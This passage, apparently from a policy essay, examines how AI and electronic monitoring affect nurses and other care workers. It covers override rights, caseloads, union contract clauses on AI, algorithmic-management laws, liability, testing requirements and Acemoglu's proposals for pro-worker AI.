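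Close monitoring can help patients too. Hospital staff often clean their hands less than half the times they should, which spreads infections. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units where staff wore radio badges. Sensors recorded whether each person used a soap or sanitizer dispenser when entering or leaving a patient's room.

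Hand-washing rose sharply once individual monitoring began, but the improvement gradually shrank over three and a half years. When some units stopped monitoring, hand-washing there fell below its level before the badges were introduced, which surprised the researchers. Staff may have come to think of hand-washing as something they did for the system, so they had less reason to do it once monitoring stopped. Managers of the units that gave up the badges may also have lost interest in hygiene generally.

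The study measured dispenser use, not infections, but the two are related closely enough that more washing is almost certainly good for patients. The badges gave the hospital more control over how staff worked but no obvious way to lower their pay. A hospital that stops using the badges may end up worse off than if it had never adopted them.

### Overrides, discipline and caseloads

The biggest difference between the note-taking trials and nH Predict was what happened when a worker disagreed with the software. A doctor could delete a bad sentence or leave the program off, while a case manager who thought a patient needed another week of care had to explain a missed target. A right to override the software is therefore of little use to workers if using it counts against them.

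Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when the hospital's software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The standard treatment includes a large dose of fluid. Hart realized that the woman was on dialysis, which meant so much fluid could be dangerous, and he objected. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol, and the treatment changed only after a doctor intervened. According to Euronews (2025), nurses' unions want members to be protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Such protection would have helped Hart more than a button to dismiss the alert. It would also protect nurses who are wrong to ignore a warning, so hospitals would still need to review these decisions.

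Using the data for discipline also changes what workers do when the software gives no orders. In KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former Kaiser Permanente nurses who advise patients by phone say that managers routinely criticize nurses whose calls last more than 15 minutes, or call them in to discuss their performance. Nurses who have been called in have a reason to keep later calls under 15 minutes, even if nobody orders them to hang up.

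It is unclear whether this harms patients. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026) reports that the news organization CalMatters asked the state regulator in 2024 for patients' complaints about Kaiser's call times and found none. But a caller can't easily know which question the nurse would have asked next, and the nurses don't learn what happens after the call. The hospital badges also tracked individuals, but a nurse could comply by doing what was good for the patient.

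A heavier caseload can also use up the time saved. Suppose a nurse works a 12-hour shift with five patients and spends half an hour on each one's chart, which leaves 114 minutes for each patient. If software cuts charting by 30 percent, the nurse has 123 minutes for each. If the hospital then assigns a sixth patient, each gets only 99. Charting time per patient falls by 30 percent in either case, so a hospital that advertises the reduction should also publish how many patients each nurse had before and after.

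A heavier caseload can worsen hygiene as well as reduce the time each patient gets. In a separate study of more than 4,000 hospital staff, Dai and colleagues found that hand-washing fell by 8.7 percentage points between the start and the end of a typical 12-hour shift. It fell further when the work was more intense, and recovered more after a longer break between shifts. A hospital that uses software to fill every spare minute, or to schedule nurses for consecutive long shifts, may need the badges to reverse some of the resulting decline in hand-washing.

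## What contracts, liability and regulation change

A rule can change an employer's decision about AI by limiting what the employer gains at workers' expense, making it pay for more of the harm, or requiring it to test the system first. In the earlier example, the employer with a transfer gain of 60 would buy the test if a contract cut that gain below 50, or if the cost to it of a bad system rose from 100 to more than 110. Taxes and research grants act earlier, by changing which tools companies build.

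### Nurses' contracts

Nurses have pushed for AI clauses partly because they don't trust hospitals to introduce the technology carefully. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 National Nurses United members, 60 percent didn't trust their employers to put patient safety first, and 29 percent said they couldn't override AI with their own judgment, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The union campaigns on this issue, so its members may be more worried than other nurses.

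A nurse at Munson, a hospital in Traverse City, Michigan, asked what happens if a blood pressure cuff isn't on the patient properly and the computer simply takes in the number (Interlochen Public Radio (2026)). The union told Interlochen Public Radio in June that Munson's new contract defines AI and requires the hospital to notify the union of new AI tools and offer a meeting.

In Pittsburgh, about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General Hospital ratified a contract on October 26, 2026, eleven days after voting 99 percent to authorize a strike. The contract runs until October 2029 and includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. According to the union's summary, reported in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026), the agreement protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. The summary doesn't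 include what the hospital must do before it introduces a new system.

Some earlier contracts go further. The 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to National Nurses United. Pat Kane, who runs the New York State Nurses Association, says nurses at South Shore University Hospital won the right in 2025 to review AI before the hospital introduces it. *Summary of Contract Changes*, from the Ohio State University nurses' union (OSUNO), describes a more general promise about nurses' judgment.

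| Hospital | What the clause requires | What would probably break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission (2024) | Union approval before the hospital uses AI | Using AI without approval |
| South Shore (2025) | Review by nurses before AI is introduced | Introducing AI without a review |
| Munson (2026) | Notice of new AI and an offer to meet | No notice or no offer |
| Montefiore (2026) | A meeting to avoid effects on staffing or care | AI reduces staffing and no meeting takes place |
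| Allegheny General (2026) | Protection of staffing ratios and judgment | Fewer nurses than the ratios require |
| Ohio State (date not given) | AI will "complement, not diminish or replace" nurses' judgment | AI takes over a nurse's judgment |

Most of these descriptions come from unions, which have reason to make their terms sound strong.

An American union normally enforces a contract by filing a grievance, and an arbitrator decides the case if the two sides can't settle it. A union can fairly easily prove that a hospital skipped a review or failed to send a notice, but it is much harder to prove that software diminished a nurse's judgment, especially if the nurse could technically have ignored the software. Definitions matter too, as in Montefiore's dispute over whether its contractor's software counts as AI.

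Notice and a meeting don't prevent layoffs, so they do little to limit the transfer gain. A guarantee of another job at the same pay would remove most of the gain. Staffing ratios also help, since a hospital that must keep one nurse for every five patients can't use faster charting to give each nurse a sixth patient. Allegheny General's ratios may protect its bedside nurses more than any contract language about AI. They might not protect nurses who review insurance claims, whose work doesn't involve a fixed number of patients.

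The same contract raises pay by nearly 16 percent on average over three years. That makes replacing a nurse more profitable, so nurses need the protection more.

Some agreements on AI can leave a union worse off than a contract that doesn't mention it. Federal law generally requires private employers to bargain with a union before changing pay or working conditions. AAUP's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026), a guide for university staff, warns that sending AI questions to a joint committee can waive the right to bargain over new technology. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an example of what an employer might prefer, lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns at a committee.

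Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions tried a more cooperative approach in 2025. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls their agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer to give workers a voice throughout the process. But the participants understood "inception" differently. The difference could matter a great deal, because a hospital that consults its staff after signing a vendor contract has already made the main decision.

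Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these clauses changes what hospitals buy, how they test it, or how patients fare. Mission Hospital would be a good place to study this because its owner, HCA, uses the Timpani scheduling software at many other hospitals. Researchers could compare how HCA introduces such tools with and without a union veto. Penn State's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders* keeps a collection of contract clauses that would help with a broader study.

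The evidence for staffing ratios is better. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum ratios on many wards in 27 public hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others and found that the ratios led to fewer deaths and readmissions and to shorter stays. They estimated that the savings were about twice the cost of the extra nurses. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that a clause preventing AI from eroding good ratios could benefit patients a lot.

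### Laws on algorithmic management

Contracts protect only people with a union, about one in ten workers in the United States. Laws on algorithmic management can give everyone else some of the same protections.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who get their work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether they will join a union. A person must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must also review the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

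The directive also requires platforms to give the staff who oversee automated decisions the authority to overrule those decisions, and forbids disciplining or dismissing staff for doing so. This protection doesn't extend to workers who disobey the automated system. The directive could cover an app that sends aides to people's homes, but it doesn't cover a hospital that schedules its own nurses.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to judge its effects. But an earlier case shows that courts can enforce a requirement for human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied existing data protection law to a case about drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

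California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems for decisions about workers' jobs, and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it would require businesses to send notices about even innocuous tools. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. As introduced, it kept the central idea that a person must check an automated judgment before an employer acts on it.

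Many businesses that use software in place of human judgment for important employment decisions must comply with separate regulations from California's privacy agency by January 1, 2027. But the underlying privacy law generally exempts nonprofits, which run many of the state's hospitals. An employer may also avoid the rules by having a manager genuinely review each decision, which would be a good result if the manager has time to do it properly.

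These laws limit some methods of labor control more than they limit the income an employer can gain from it. For example, a manager can still personally approve a schedule that no nurse wants.

### Making employers pay for harm

Liability could make an employer more careful without restricting its choice of tools. The Economic Policy Institute recommends holding firms legally responsible for the decisions their hiring software makes, and giving regulators enough access to audit it for bias. A similar rule in health care would stop a hospital from blaming its software vendor when a patient is hurt.

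Such a rule works only if somebody notices the harm. A family that doesn't know a hospital left something out of an insurance claim has no reason to sue. Even when families do sue, the lawsuits may give owners little financial reason to improve care. David Studdert and colleagues (2011) studied nearly 1,500 American nursing homes and found that those with the best inspection records had a 40 percent chance of facing a claim in a given year, compared with 47 percent for those with the worst.

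Access to records could make liability more effective. Software often logs what it recommended and what staff did next, which is more than a family can learn about an ordinary missed visit. But the employer holds the log, so the law would need to require employers to keep it and give courts and regulators the power to obtain it.

Organizations must also be equally liable for errors made by people and by software. NEDA, the eating disorders association, gave legal duties and insurance premiums as two of its reasons for closing its helpline. An organization that faces more legal risk for a volunteer's bad advice than for a chatbot's has a reason to use the chatbot. A hospital can create a similar imbalance by requiring a nurse to approve AI drafts and then blaming the nurse for errors in them.

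### Required testing and limits on AI in care

A testing requirement takes away the employer's choice to skip the test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews some medical software, such as programs that help read scans. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a medical device. This exempts much of the billing and scheduling software that affects care workers from FDA review. Hospitals also test their administrative models less than their clinical ones.

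Workplace safety law could be one way to close this gap. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) suggest in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that health and safety rules may need to limit untested AI where it could put workers at risk, including through intrusive monitoring. A scheduling system that causes exhaustion could fall under such a rule. They offer these limits as one example of how workers might gain a voice, and don't specify what testing would be sufficient.

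Several states have restricted what AI can do in care instead of requiring tests. An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They can still use it for paperwork and, with a client's consent, to record and transcribe sessions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

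The Illinois law would stop a clinic from replacing its therapists with a chatbot, however good. But it exempts peer support, as well as self-help and educational material that doesn't claim to be therapy. An organization that replaced a volunteer helpline with a scripted course on body image could therefore argue that the law didn't apply. NEDA's chatbot was originally such a course.

Rules on titles are much weaker. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred AI systems from using titles such as "registered nurse", and California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. These rules help patients know who or what they are talking to, but they don't prevent a hospital from giving a nurse's work to software with a different name.

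California also requires health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. This is a sensible minimum, but doctors already signed off on UnitedHealth's denials while the company's case managers had to stay close to an algorithm's forecast. A stronger rule would also cover the targets set for case managers.

State laws like these may not last. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reported in April that the White House was urging Congress to overturn state AI rules. Union leaders objected while trying to win protections through bargaining.

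### Changing which tools companies build

Acemoglu and his coauthors want the government to encourage "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They compare two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One tells an untrained person exactly what to do, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. The other suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who needs experience to use the advice. Both could make repairs cheaper, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

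They argue that the market supplies too few tools of the second kind. Managers in conflict with a union may prefer technology that makes them less dependent on its members, and managers elsewhere may want to capture worker rents. Developers then build what these customers buy. They also blame a belief among AI researchers that the highest goal is a machine that can outperform people at everything.

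Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals:

- directing AI in health care and education toward tools that support workers
- building AI expertise in government
- using research grants to study how people and AI can work together
- awarding public money through competitions
- taxing labor and automation more equally
- enforcing antitrust law against dominant AI companies
- giving workers a voice in how AI is developed and used
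- protecting workers' expertise from uncompensated use as training data
- loosening occupational licensing

The government has a lot of influence in health care because public insurance pays 43 percent of the bill. It could, for example, pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI to do work once reserved for doctors. Acemoglu and colleagues note that federal incentives and penalties helped raise the share of hospitals with electronic records from about 10 percent to nearly all of them in less than a decade. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it may not have spread the best one, since some nurses spend much of a shift typing.

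Their tax proposal follows most directly from the problem of wasteful automation. Suppose an hour of a worker's time costs $20 before tax, and software that does the same work costs $22. With a 25 percent tax on labor and 5 percent on software, the employer pays $25 for the worker and $23.10 for the software, so it buys the software even though it uses more resources. With a 15 percent tax on both, the worker costs $23 and the software $25.30. These rates are invented, but earlier work cited in the paper found that the American tax code favors automation. A higher tax on software would also apply to a program that helps nurses, unless officials could distinguish it from software that replaces workers.

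The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell them apart reliably. Experts earn high wages partly because their expertise is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same capability can make that expertise less valuable. Education has this effect too, and hardly anyone considers universal literacy bad for workers. Gans also points to the authors' example of an AI teaching assistant, which might help skilled teachers or let less skilled people replace them. He thinks policy should start with a specific market failure, and that most of the nine proposals are things the authors would like anyway.

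The criticism of the definition is persuasive. Acemoglu and his coauthors accept part of it, since they conclude that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. But they do identify a market failure, because a firm can profit from automation that destroys rents and lowers total output. Few of their proposals address that failure. Research grants, for example, might produce a better tool for nurses, but a hospital would still have just as much reason to buy a tool that replaces them.

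Part of their case also depends on AI making too many mistakes to work alone, and that part becomes less convincing as AI improves. The argument about rents doesn't have this weakness, because an employer can capture rents whether or not the system works well.

The Economic Policy Institute thinks that AI-specific labor policy would do little for workers. It gives the example of hiring software that rejected applicants who had been unemployed for more than six months. Banning the filter might have helped one unemployed person get a job, but another would have missed out, because there were too few jobs. The institute would rather make it easier to form unions, improve unemployment insurance and keep unemployment low. It does support AI terms in union contracts, where workers can adapt them to their own workplace.

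This fits much of the evidence on monitoring and rents, since employers can gain less at the expense of workers who can easily find equally good jobs. Stronger unions may also help patients. Adam Dean and colleagues (2022) found that Covid death rates among residents were about 11 percent lower in unionized American nursing homes than in nonunion ones, after adjusting for other differences. Unionized homes may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

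But higher union wages also give employers more reason to automate, as the models of rents predict, so workers may need some control over technology as well as general bargaining power. Bargaining power also can't solve problems that don't hurt workers. UnitedHealth, for example, could have doubled its case managers' pay without giving a patient another day in a nursing home.

### What restrictions can cost patients

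Rules that protect workers' jobs can raise the price of care or keep useful tools from patients. Acemoglu and colleagues report that occupational licensing generally raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. The American Medical Association has spent decades resisting wider roles for nurse practitioners, though they can handle many of the tasks once limited to doctors. The Illinois therapy law could have similar effects. Therapists keep their clients, but people who can't afford a therapist may get no help, and the law makes no exception for chatbots that perform well in trials.

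A union with a veto could also block a good tool or demand large concessions in return for its consent. Some evidence suggests that giving workers more say need not discourage investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied a German reform that ended the requirement for certain new companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Companies that still had worker representatives invested more in equipment and buildings. But a minority of board seats gives workers much less power than a veto, and German labor relations are unusually cooperative.

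Testing requirements delay deployment. Suppose a tool would prevent 20 deaths a year if it works and cause 20 if it doesn't, and only a six-month test would show which. If hospitals would use the tool for ten years, requiring the test saves lives on average unless the tool is more than 95 percent likely to work. If they would replace it after two years, the threshold falls to 80 percent, because the delay takes up more of the tool's useful life. Companies update AI systems often, so requiring a full new test for every update could do real harm.

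A good trial can reduce this drawback by giving some patients the tool while researchers test it, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.
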